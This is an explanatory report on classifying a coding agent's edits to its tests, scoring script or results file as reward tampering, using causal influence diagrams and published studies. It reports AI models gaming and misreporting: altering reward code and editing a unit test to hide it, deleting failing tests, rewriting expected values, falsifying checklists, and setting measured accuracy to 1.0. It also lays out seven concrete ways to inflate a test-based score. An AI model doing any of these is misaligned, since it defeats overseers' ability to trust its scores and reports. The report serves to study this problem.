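# Which Kind of Reward Tampering Is It When a Coding Agent Edits Its Tests?

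## How tests turn a coding agent's work into a score

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a programming task, such as fixing a bug or building a program from a written description. People usually judge the result with tests, small programs that run the agent's code and check whether it does what it should. They often turn the test results into a score. During training, that score is the agent's reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more common.

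Many agents can change the files that hold the tests. An agent can therefore raise its score without improving its code, by changing the tests, the checker or the script that computes the score. Any such change counts as a test edit here. A test edit looks like reward tampering, which is an agent's interference with the function that computes its reward, the inputs to that function or any way of updating it. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues divide reward tampering by whether the agent targets the reward function, the feedback that shapes the function, or the function's input. Test edits are hard to classify this way, partly because it is unclear whether a test is part of the function or part of its input. Some test edits may not be tampering at all.

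### From code to score

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. For example, a test in the documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing tools, converts "foo" to capitals and compares the result with the expected value, "FOO". The test fails if the program returns anything else. A collection of tests is a test suite, and the program that executes the suite and reports the outcome is a test runner. Tests are ordinary code in ordinary files. The documentation recommends keeping them in separate files from the code they check, partly because programmers are then less tempted to change a test to fit the code.

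A scoring script converts the test runner's report into a score. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes one version of this process. Harbor is a framework for building and running tasks for agents. Whoever writes a task supplies a test script, which runs the tests and writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Harbor then reads that file to determine whether the agent succeeded.

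Other systems convert test results into a score elsewhere. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel, used a parser in the benchmark's own code, separate from the individual tasks, to turn the printed test output into a pass or a fail. Harbor moved this step into the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one short function that saves the agent's program and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. It uses the test runner's exit code instead of a results file to tell whether the tests passed.

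There are two common scoring rules, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write both down. Suppose a problem has K tests, and let s_k be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it does not. The pass rate is

r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The conventional all-or-nothing reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise. The pass rate instead gives partial credit, which provides a signal to learn from on problems that no attempt solves completely. In experiments with three language models, though, Li and colleagues found that partial credit did not reliably produce models that were better at programming. A program can pass most tests by taking a shortcut, while a nearly correct one can fail several because it needs a minor fix.

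### Training, evaluation and ordinary use

A coding agent that edits a test file may or may not have a reward at stake, depending on who is running the agent and why.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 5,545 training tasks from open-source projects by removing a piece of working functionality from each codebase and asking the agent to restore it. The tests stay outside the agent's workspace until it has finished. The grader then adds them, runs them and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The model attempts each task 32 times and is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the attempt's behaviour more or less likely according to the result.

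A benchmark evaluation computes a score in much the same way, but the model does not learn from it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and an outcome as the final state of the environment. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent says in its closing message. For coding agents, the grader is usually a test suite. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that, on this widely used benchmark of real bug reports, a fix counts only if it passes every test, including the regression tests that passed before the fix. The result may affect which model a company releases or a customer buys. The vocabulary does not always distinguish evaluation from training, since Harbor's "reward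 file" has the same name whether or not anyone trains on the number inside it.

In ordinary use, a coding agent's work typically gets no score. A developer asks for a bug fix, the agent runs the project's tests along the way, and the developer looks at the outcome. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a case from such use, in which an assistant met some failing tests and, in the developer's words, "just casually deleted my test file". No reward was being computed, so the deletion could not have raised one. Perhaps the assistant had picked up the habit in training, where such deletions might have raised its reward, but the developer's complaint alone is not enough to establish that.

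Use and training can also overlap. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns its users' reactions into reward signals and trains its Composer model on them. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. A Composer user who complains about a missing test file may be supplying a reward without knowing it, and that reward would come from the complaint rather than the tests.

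### Ten tests and a score of 0.6

The example used throughout is a repository (a project's folder of code) that calculates delivery charges for an online shop. It comes with a written specification and ten tests. A runner executes the tests and writes the number passed and the total to a results file. A scoring script reads the file and divides the number passed by the total. The repository is a training task, so this fraction is the agent's reward.

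When the agent stops working on the code, tests 1 to 6 pass. Tests 7, 8 and 9 fail because the code gets some foreign orders wrong. Test 10 fails because its expected value is wrong. The specification makes delivery free for orders of 50 euros or more, so the agent's code correctly charges nothing on an order of exactly 50 euros, but the expected value is a charge of 5 euros.

The results file therefore holds a 6 and a 10, and the score is 0.6. The user wanted the score to reflect the specification, which the code meets on seven of the ten points, so the intended score is 0.7. The two scores differ before the agent has edited anything.

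Wrong tests like number 10 are common enough in real benchmarks. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of the company's models had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the sample contained only problems the model struggled with. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which found that roughly 30% of tasks were broken. In some of those tasks the prompt contradicted the tests, and in others the tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Zhong and colleagues produce wrong tests on purpose. In one of their tasks, the correct answer to a counting problem is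 2, but they changed the expected value to 3 so that no correct program could pass.

### Seven edits

Now suppose the agent leaves its code unchanged and makes one of seven other edits. The table gives the resulting score under the example's pass-rate rule and under the all-or-nothing rule. With no edit, the scores are 0.6 and 0. The scores the user intended are 0.7 and 0.

| Edit | What changes | Results the script reads | Pass rate | All-or-nothing |
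|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The expected values in the four failing tests | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | The four failing tests disappear | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | The scoring script always returns 1.0 | 6 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | The results file | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| E | The agent, asked to write the tests, writes ten trivial ones | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| F | A copy of the tests that the grader replaces before scoring | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
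| G | The expected value in test 10 only | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 |

Edit A replaces each failing test's expected value with whatever the code returns. For tests 7, 8 and 9, this makes the code's faulty output count as correct. For test 10, it puts in the value the specification already called for, so edit A contains edit G. Someone reading the changes line by line would find three bad ones and one good one, all of the same form.

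Edit B raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0 only because the runner counts the tests again on each run. If the scoring script, which the agent never touched, always divided by ten, deleting the four tests would leave the score at 0.6.

Edits C and D both produce a score of 1.0. After edit C, the results file still correctly records six passes out of ten, but the scoring script ignores it. Edit D changes only the results file, so the script correctly calculates a score from false numbers. Because edit D leaves the tests and the scoring script alone, calling it a test edit stretches the term slightly.

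Edit E starts with the same shop code, but the repository has no tests yet and the user asks the agent to write them. It writes ten that pass whatever the code does. The agent has altered no existing test, but a suite that properly covered the specification's ten points would have given this code 0.7. Developers who train agents to write tests have to guard against this. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the agent writes both the fix and its test, and part of the reward depends on whether the test catches faulty variants of the code. A test that always passes would catch none. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes the tests, the surrounding software checks and freezes them, and a second agent repairs the code but cannot change the tests.

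Edit F makes the same changes as edit A, but to a copy of the tests that doesn't affect the score. The agent may run that copy and see ten passes, and a developer watching it may see them too. The grader then restores the original tests, so the score stays at 0.6. Similar arrangements exist in practice. Ye and colleagues add their tests only at grading, and Zhong and colleagues revert modified tests during scoring in one of their settings.

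Edit G corrects the one wrong test and brings the score to the intended 0.7. Zhong and colleagues told their agents not to modify tests and counted any pass that relied on a modified test as cheating. In their strictest prompt, they told agents to stop and explain the flaw if they found a flawed test. Under instructions like these, edit G would break a rule even though it makes the score more accurate.

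GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. In an example group of four attempts (real groups are larger), three make no edit and score 0.6, and one makes edit A and scores 1.0. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.173. The attempt with edit A gets a value of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so training pushes the model toward edit A. If the fourth attempt makes edit G instead, it scores 0.7, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. That attempt also gets about +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the two gains, so in a group like this one, training encourages correcting a mistaken test exactly as strongly as falsifying three good ones. If the fourth attempt makes edit F, all four scores are equal and the algorithm learns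 nothing from the group.

Five of the seven edits produce the same score, 1.0, by changing the tests, the scoring script or the results file, or by writing a test suite where none existed. Edits A and G change the same kind of thing, but their scores differ by 0.3. For each of the seven edits, is the agent tampering with its reward? If so, is it tampering with the reward function, the feedback that shapes that function, or the function's input?

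## How causal diagrams define reward tampering

Answering those questions requires a definition of tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) begins with agents that collect reward without doing their task, which researchers often call reward hacking. It distinguishes gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, from tampering, in which the agent modifies that process. An agent normally earns reward by meeting its objective, for instance by guessing the right label for a picture. A tampering agent instead changes the objective to match the world, for instance by making every label count as right.

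Everitt and Hutter define reward tampering precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what. Each kind of tampering corresponds to a path through such a graph.

### Decisions, chance events and rewards

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of nodes. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Round chance nodes stand for anything else that can turn out in more than one way, such as the contents of a file. Diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), these quantities are the rewards.

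A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each chance or utility node has a probability distribution over its values given its parents' values. The arrows never form a loop. In the formal definition in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), utility nodes also have no outgoing arrows.

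Arrows into a decision node, unlike other arrows, are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides. They are usually drawn as dotted lines. The agent follows a policy π(A | Pa_A), which gives the probability of each action A given the values of the decision's parents, Pa_A. The agent cannot react to anything that has no link to the decision.

In a causal diagram of the delivery-charge repository, the decision node is the agent's choice of edits. The code, the tests, the results file and the scoring script are chance nodes, and the score is the utility node. Arrows run from the edits to all four files. Arrows also run from the code and the tests to the results file, and from the results file and the scoring script to the score. The specification has an information link to the decision because the agent reads it before starting work.

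Influence diagrams began as a tool for helping people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system trained to optimise an objective will do.

### The path rule

A decision can affect only the nodes downstream of it. Changing a node can affect the agent's reward only if a reward lies downstream of that node. An instrumental goal is something the agent can bring about that in turn raises its reward, so influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

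*Agent Incentives* describes influence through a node X with a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}. This is the utility the agent would get if everything stayed at its default except X, which would take the value it has under decision d. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the agent can, to a first approximation, benefit from controlling X, or suffer from losing control of it, if U_{X_d} differs from U for some d.

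In the shop example, the default is to make no edit, so U is 0.6. Let X be the code and d a complete repair of the foreign orders. Tests 7, 8 and 9 then pass, but test 10 still fails because its expected value is wrong, so U_{X_d} is 0.9. If X is instead the tests and d is edit A, which makes the four failing tests expect whatever the code returns, U_{X_d} is 1.0. The agent can gain by editing either the code or the tests, and it gains more by editing the tests. The arrows in the diagram don't show which edit is honest work and which is cheating.

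The rule needs refining for edit F, which changes a copy of the tests that the grader replaces before scoring. The copy has no arrow to the results file, but it can still affect the score indirectly, because the agent may run the copy, read the output and then change its code. According to Everitt and Hutter, if every path from a node X to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to get better information from it. They reserve the term "tampering incentive" for nodes that the agent can use to control its reward by some other route. The copy in edit F is not such a node, and falsifying it only makes it less informative.

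That conclusion assumes that the agent knows how the grading works. Everitt and Hutter usually let one diagram describe both the environment and the agent's beliefs about it, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to learn the relevant facts eventually. An agent that has never learned that the grader restores the tests may believe that its copy affects the results, and a diagram of its beliefs would then have an arrow from the copy to the results. We would need that diagram to predict the agent's behaviour, and the diagram of the environment to predict its score.

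The path rule can rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot show that one exists. Without a directed path from X to a reward, the agent never gains by influencing X, while with one it might. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) contains the theorem behind this rule. Once irrelevant information links are removed, a directed path from X to a reward exists if and only if intervening on X is worthwhile under some choice of probabilities for the diagram, though not necessarily under all. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore say that a diagram "admits" an incentive, meaning that at least one model with those arrows has it.

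Suppose the agent in the shop repository can delete tests but cannot alter them in any other way. Deleting the four failing tests, as in edit B, raises the score if the runner recounts the tests, but not if the scoring script always divides by ten. Both cases have the same diagram because the tests affect the score in each. Even in the second case, deleting a passing test would lower the score.

Everitt and Hutter claim only that standard reinforcement learning agents "may" have an incentive to tamper with the reward function. A footnote gives an exception, a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. They also caution that incentives indicate behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, and that a real agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, training data and random seed.

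### Changing the reward function

The usual setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time t the environment is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over an episode.

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so the reward at each step is

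R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

In the version with reward tampering, a program somewhere in the agent's surroundings computes the reward, and the agent can get at it. The grid represents this with two extra tiles that hold the program's parameters, Θ^R_diamond and Θ^R_rock:

R_t = Θ^R_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The parameters start at +1 and −1, which reproduces the original reward. Each flips sign when the agent stands on its tile.

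If the agent brings one diamond to the goal area, it gets a reward of 1 per step, which is also the result's value to the user. If it adds a rock, the reward falls to 0. But if it has first stepped on the rock tile, it gets 1 + 1 = 2 per step for the same diamond and rock, while their value to the user is still 0. The agent therefore gets the most reward by flipping the rock parameter and filling the goal area with diamonds and rocks.

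The general form is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t).

R is a fixed formula, and the reward parameter Θ^R_t determines how it evaluates a state. S_t holds the rest of the environment, such as the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds. The implemented reward function, R(·; Θ^R_t), computes the reward at time t. An action can affect the next reward through the state, by moving objects into the goal area (A_1 → S_2 → R_2), or through the reward parameter, by changing what the objects are worth (A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2).

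The diagram shows only that an agent might gain from the second path, so an experiment is needed to find out whether it will use it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report one in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post that accompanied the paper. They used a variant modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the agent can push words on the grid that state the rules. The grid has more rocks than diamonds, and a standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to get more reward by moving the reward word and collecting rocks. It got more reward than an agent designed to judge outcomes by its current reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. Because tampering takes only a few steps in such a small grid, the result is weak evidence of how often agents would find such a route in a large environment.

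The 2019 grid treats the initial parameters as what the user wants, but real reward functions often start out wrong, as the shop's test 10 does. The paper's later version, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (*Synthese*, 2021), drops this assumption. Everitt and Hutter, now joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, separate the implemented reward function, R(·; Θ^R_t), from the one the user intended, R(·; Θ^R_*). Each state S_t then has two values, the reward R(S_t; Θ^R_t) that the agent receives and the reward R(S_t; Θ^R_*) that it should have received.

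Their grid starts with the wrong reward parameters and includes a tile for the user, so a change to the parameters may be a correction rather than tampering. The model represents both kinds of change with an update distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next parameter, Θ^R_{t+1}. The agent's behaviour can affect the outcome, so an arrow from an action to Θ^R_{t+1} covers both an agent that rewrites its reward program and one that goes to its user and gets corrected.

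To tell these apart, the paper introduces intended-RF conditions ("RF" is short for reward function), under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one. In the grid, one such condition might be that only the user sets the parameters. Reward-function tampering is any influence on the implemented reward function that works by breaking one of these conditions. An agent that visits the user and receives better parameters has influenced its reward function without tampering, but an agent that changes a parameter itself has tampered, even if the user wanted the new value.

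The 2019 version made a similar but looser distinction based on the source of the change. Tampering comes from the agent, correction from the user, and accidents from neither. Conditions are more exact, but someone has to be able to state them. If a user never considered whether an agent might change the reward program, the agent has no explicit condition to break, and an observer has to work out what the user was relying on.

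Everitt and Hutter's other examples are mostly hypothetical. In one, a program that manages a computer system notices that a variable in memory rises and falls exactly with its reward. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again. A partly real example comes from some versions of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to set its own score.

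### Learning the reward function from feedback

Often nobody can write down a good reward function, so developers train one on people's judgements, for example by asking a person which of two attempts is better. Everitt and Hutter call this online reward modelling when the feedback keeps arriving while the agent works. At each step the user supplies data D_t, and a reward model RM turns all the data so far into a parameter:

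Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t).

The reward is R(S_t; Θ^R_t) as before. The agent can raise it by reaching better states or by feedback tampering, which means influencing the data that determine which states count as better. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a city puts an AI system in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public money, and the system learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can submit the form itself, and soon it approves all of its own actions. An agent could also stop its user from giving feedback, or ask leading questions to get the answer it wants. In the grid version, the agent has two sources of feedback, an expert and a fool.

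Proper and improper influence are harder to separate in systems trained on human ratings than in the grid with the parameter tiles. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, apply the path rule to such systems, including one that recommends posts and learns from the number of "likes". A person has to see a post before rating it, so the recommender's choices must be able to affect the rating. The same path lets the recommender earn more likes by manipulating the user's emotions, and removing that path from the diagram would also remove the feedback.

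### Changing what the reward function sees

A reward function in the real world rarely has access to the full state. It receives information about the state, from a camera for instance. Everitt and Hutter write this as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t),

where O_t is the observation and Θ^O_t determines how the observation depends on the state. The reward function then evaluates O_t in place of S_t. Tampering with the reward function's input, or RF-input tampering, follows the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2.

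In this version of the grid, the reward function's input covers only the agent's own tile and the eight around it. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that input, and the fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera. The agent can fill the input with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area, where the reward function counts them. This changes neither the formula that turns diamonds into reward nor the number of real diamonds in the goal area.

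The grid agent uses the same camera as the reward function, so once the observations are faked, the agent can't see the real grid either. It does best to memorise the way to the goal area first. Sharing a camera therefore gives the agent some reason to keep the observations accurate. Everitt and Hutter point out that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sources of information, since the agent can then falsify the reward function's source and navigate by its own.

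An agent also changes the reward function's input by acting, and most of this is legitimate. Moving a diamond into the goal area changes the camera's picture by changing the facts. Turning or refocusing the camera changes how the picture relates to the facts, but this is also legitimate if the user has allowed the robot to do it. The 2021 definition excludes both cases by defining RF-input tampering as changing how the information given to the reward function relates to the facts, beyond the range the user intended. As with the intended-RF conditions, applying the definition requires judging what the user intended.

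### From three types to two

The division into types has changed over time. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report that the 2019 paper superseded, started from three ways of setting up reinforcement learning: a programmer fixes the reward function before the agent starts, a human hands out the rewards directly, or the agent learns its reward function through interaction. For each setup, the report went through the nodes of a causal graph and considered how each could go wrong. A function, such as the reward function, might be flawed from the start or change later, and a signal, such as an observation, might mislead or be improperly changed.

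Some examples changed category between the 2018 and 2019 schemes. In 2018, the program that raises a variable in memory illustrated corruption of the reward *signal*, which was a separate heading from corruption of the reward function. In 2019 that heading is gone, and the same example illustrates reward-function tampering. A self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, and so appears to have arrived when it has not, was a case of a misspecified observation function in 2018 and of RF-input tampering in 2019. The examples themselves did not change, so anyone using this literature to classify a real incident should say which version they are using.

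The August 2019 version has the three types described above. The 2021 version has two, and it counts feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering. This is because Θ^R_t depends on D_1, …, D_t, so falsified data change the implemented reward function. If the user was relying on the data being genuine, the agent has broken an intended-RF condition, and the 2021 definition already applies.

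The two cases seemed more different in 2019 partly because of where Everitt and Hutter drew the boundary of the agent. They placed the reward function outside the agent when analyzing reward-function tampering, but when analyzing feedback they made the reward model part of the agent, with data coming in from outside. They mentioned that the two views can be combined, and they included a joint diagram in an appendix.

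From here on, this report keeps the three types, because it matters in practice whether an agent changed a scoring program or the examples from which someone builds one. Under the 2021 definitions, feedback tampering is also reward-function tampering, so both labels can apply to the same act. Other writers use the term "reward tampering" more narrowly than either version. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists it among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with causal diagrams, and describes it as a system's ability to modify its reward function directly. Taken literally, this description excludes the fake diamonds.

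### Limits of the models

The models cover online learning, in which the agent learns from reward while it acts. Everitt and Hutter assume a single learning phase and note that developers sometimes separate learning from deployment. In 2021 they left offline training for future work. Coding agents do not fit these models neatly because they typically earn no reward in ordinary use. A diagram of the training phase can show that editing the tests might increase reward during training, but it does not show whether the released model will still edit them, which depends on what the model learned.

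Any diagram also depends on the modeller's choice of variables. Ward and colleagues consider whether a language model's decision node should be its behaviour or its network's internal activity, and find that the answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. Everitt and Hutter raise a similar problem with inputs. There may be no clear boundary between the state and the process that produces observations from it, either in the agent's model of the world or in the environment itself.

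A standard MDP does not contain enough information to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The paper acknowledges this limit, which is the one that matters most for test edits. In a standard MDP, S_t and Θ^R_t together form one large state, and the reward is a function of that state. The grid with the parameter tiles becomes a list of situations with probabilities and rewards. The same list could describe a board game in which pulling a lever is a legitimate move that makes rocks valuable, so the MDP cannot distinguish an agent that is tampering from one that is playing well.

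Telling them apart also requires knowing which part of the state is the reward parameter and what the user intended. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the designers supply both. A coding task comes as a folder of files and a score, so for the delivery-charge repository somebody has to decide whether the ten tests belong to S_t, to Θ^R_t or to the information that the reward function receives.

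## The view that editing tests is reward-function tampering

The simplest answer is that the tests belong to the reward parameter, Θ^R_t. On this view, the tests and the scoring script together are the implemented reward function, and edits A, B and C are all reward-function tampering because each changes it. Everitt and Hutter do not apply their definitions to test suites, but the definitions allow this reading, and one passage in the 2021 paper favours it.

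### Tests as a program that returns a number

In that paper, Everitt and Hutter describe an implemented reward function as an object with well-defined input-output behaviour that converts information about the state into a number for the agent to maximise. They say it is typically a program running on a nearby computer. In the shop repository, the relevant state is the agent's code. The runner executes the tests on that code and the script turns the result into a score, so the text of the tests and the script determines what score the code gets. In the notation R(S_t; Θ^R_t), the code is S_t and that text is Θ^R_t.

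The same paper contrasts the reward function with the process that supplies its input. A reward function takes a "concrete bitstring", a specific string of 0s and 1s, and is "arbitrarily queryable", meaning that someone can find out what it would return for any input. The process that supplies the input starts from the state of the world and is harder to query. To learn what a camera would show if a diamond lay in the goal area, someone has to put a diamond there or build a good simulation of the scene.

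A test suite meets both parts of the description. A program's files are a string of bits, and anyone with the repository can run the tests on any program, including one that nobody intends to use. The table gives the pass-rate scores for three programs under the original suite and after each of three edits to it. The intended score is the fraction of the specification's ten points that the program meets.

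| Program | Intended score | Original suite | After edit A | After edit B | After edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A program that meets the whole specification | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| An empty program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The original suite scores the correct program above the agent's. Edit A reverses that order, because tests 7, 8 and 9 now require the agent's faulty output and a correct program fails them. Edit B gives both programs the same score. After edit C, even an empty program gets full marks. The programs in the rows are the same, so only the scoring function can have changed.

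An obvious objection is that the reward function may be only the scoring script, with the tests supplying its input. The script on its own also takes a bitstring, the results file, and anyone can query it with any pair of numbers. A defender of the view can reply that the test runner isn't an input process, because it starts from files and not from the state of the world. Every step between the agent's code and the score is easy to query, so there is no reason to include the script in the reward function but exclude the tests. This seems to me the best argument for the view, but it relies heavily on one remark, which the paper makes to distinguish two kinds of tampering and not to settle where a reward function begins.

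With the boundary drawn there, edit D also counts as reward-function tampering. The results file becomes an intermediate value that the function writes, so changing it interferes with the function's calculation. Everitt and Hutter mention tampering with a reward program's output as well as its source code, so an agent can meet the definition without rewriting any code.

To count as reward-function tampering, an edit must both change the reward function and break an intended-RF condition. According to Everitt and Hutter, these conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the reward function's source code. Similarly, a user who scores an agent with tests usually relies on the agent not to edit them, unless the user has given it permission. If the user was relying on this, even edit G, the correction to test 10, is tampering.

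Some recent work on coding agents uses similar language. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes the reward in its task as susceptible to tampering. The model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and its reward comes from running a test file that it can rewrite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests and expected outputs, from "evaluation-harness tampering", which covers changes to the surrounding machinery. Edits A and B are the first kind, and edit C fits the second better. If the whole path from code to score is one function, both kinds are changes to Θ^R_t.

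### The 2024 study of language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, brought the term "reward tampering" to language models. They trained a model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat, and the cheating became more serious from task to task. In the earliest, the model could gain reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned these habits would go on to change the code that computed its reward, which they never trained it to do.

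McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the tasks for OpenAI's models in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In the last one, the user asks how many training episodes have taken place, and no file contains the answer. The model can see a folder with two files, a mock version of the code that computes its reward and a unit test that checks whether anyone has altered that code.

Denison's team ran 32,768 trials of the final task, and the model changed the reward function in 45 of them, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases it also altered the test to hide the change. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, without any of the earlier tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. Its true rate is therefore very probably below about 0.003%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though 0.14% is small.

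The team then tried to remove the behaviour with more training. Training the model to be harmless, with a second model scoring its answers, made no significant difference. Training it out of the flattery it had learned at the start substantially reduced both the changes to the reward function and the cover-ups. Neither disappeared, and the model still tampered significantly more than one that had never seen the tasks.

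The study supports this view of test edits less strongly than its vocabulary suggests. The unit test in the final task guarded the reward code and did not grade the model's work. Altering the test disabled a safeguard the user relied on but left the reward function unchanged, so the tampering was the separate change to the reward function. The checklist does not obviously fit the definition of reward-function tampering either, since a false entry changes a record of the work but not the rule for scoring it. Only the 45 changes to the reward code match the definition closely, and even that code was a mock-up in a task that the researchers used only for evaluation. They measured whether a model would edit a file that it had reason to believe computed its reward.

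The researchers also made the setup artificial by deliberately rewarding dishonesty in the earlier tasks, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how the production models of the time, such as Claude 3, would behave in realistic settings.

### What later work has found

McKee-Reid and colleagues made the first attempt to repeat the result, with mixed success. They trained gpt-4o-mini on their version of the tasks three times in the usual way, with one attempt at each task. The model never changed the reward function, and two of the three runs stopped early because it had not picked up enough of the cheating to continue. They then collected training examples by letting the model see its reward, reflect and try again within one conversation. After this training, it changed the reward function in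 two of the three runs, though very rarely. The experiments were small, and some stages used only a handful of examples.

Changes to the checklist were much easier to produce than changes to the reward function. With reflection and no extra training, the most susceptible of the four OpenAI models that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested falsified the checklist in up to 97% of conversations. The same method never got gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to change the reward function. Grouping both acts under "reward tampering" hides a large difference in how readily these models did them.

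Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, had three raters assess the Anthropic study and 18 others. They advised caution about whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged that it made reward hacking "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. They left open whether models would tamper without a curriculum that taught them to cheat.

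Other work suggests that more recent models change their tests without any such curriculum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran frontier models on programming and AI research tasks that it had tried to make robust to cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that the models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by methods that included modifying the tests or the scoring code. This is much closer to edits A and C than anything in the 2024 study, because the code they tried to change was scoring their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, says that modern agents often cheat on automated tests.

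Rates from controlled experiments are harder to interpret. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small open models to improve a machine-learning system, without telling them to interfere with the evaluation. In exactly half of the runs, the agents tried to change the code that calculated or reported the result. The count includes any change to the main evaluation file, so some of these edits may have been harmless. It also pools two agent designs, so one design may have made such edits in every run and the other in none.

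Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, extend the idea of reward tampering to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own supporting software. One of their examples is a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They used a language model to audit the published records of five such systems, and it reported tampering in 18% to 85% of the rounds of revision, depending on the system. These figures include tampering with much more than scoring code, such as how a system selects and records its own versions. When they tested the auditor on edits they had planted, it missed about a quarter of the tampering and flagged about 6% of the harmless edits.

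*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made four open models exploit flawed scoring 32% to 170% more often. The models exploited the scoring rules without rewriting them, so the result concerns gaming, but it suggests that ordinary training can encourage score-seeking without a curriculum designed to produce it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides direct evidence of test rewriting during training. Its model learned to replace the checks in its test function with print statements that always pass. The experimenters had deliberately given the model write access, and they caution that production systems are not typically set up this way.

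### A hidden suite that sets the real score

In edit F, the agent does the same thing as in edit A, but the real score comes from a test suite it can't reach. If the tests are the reward function, changing them seems to be tampering here too.

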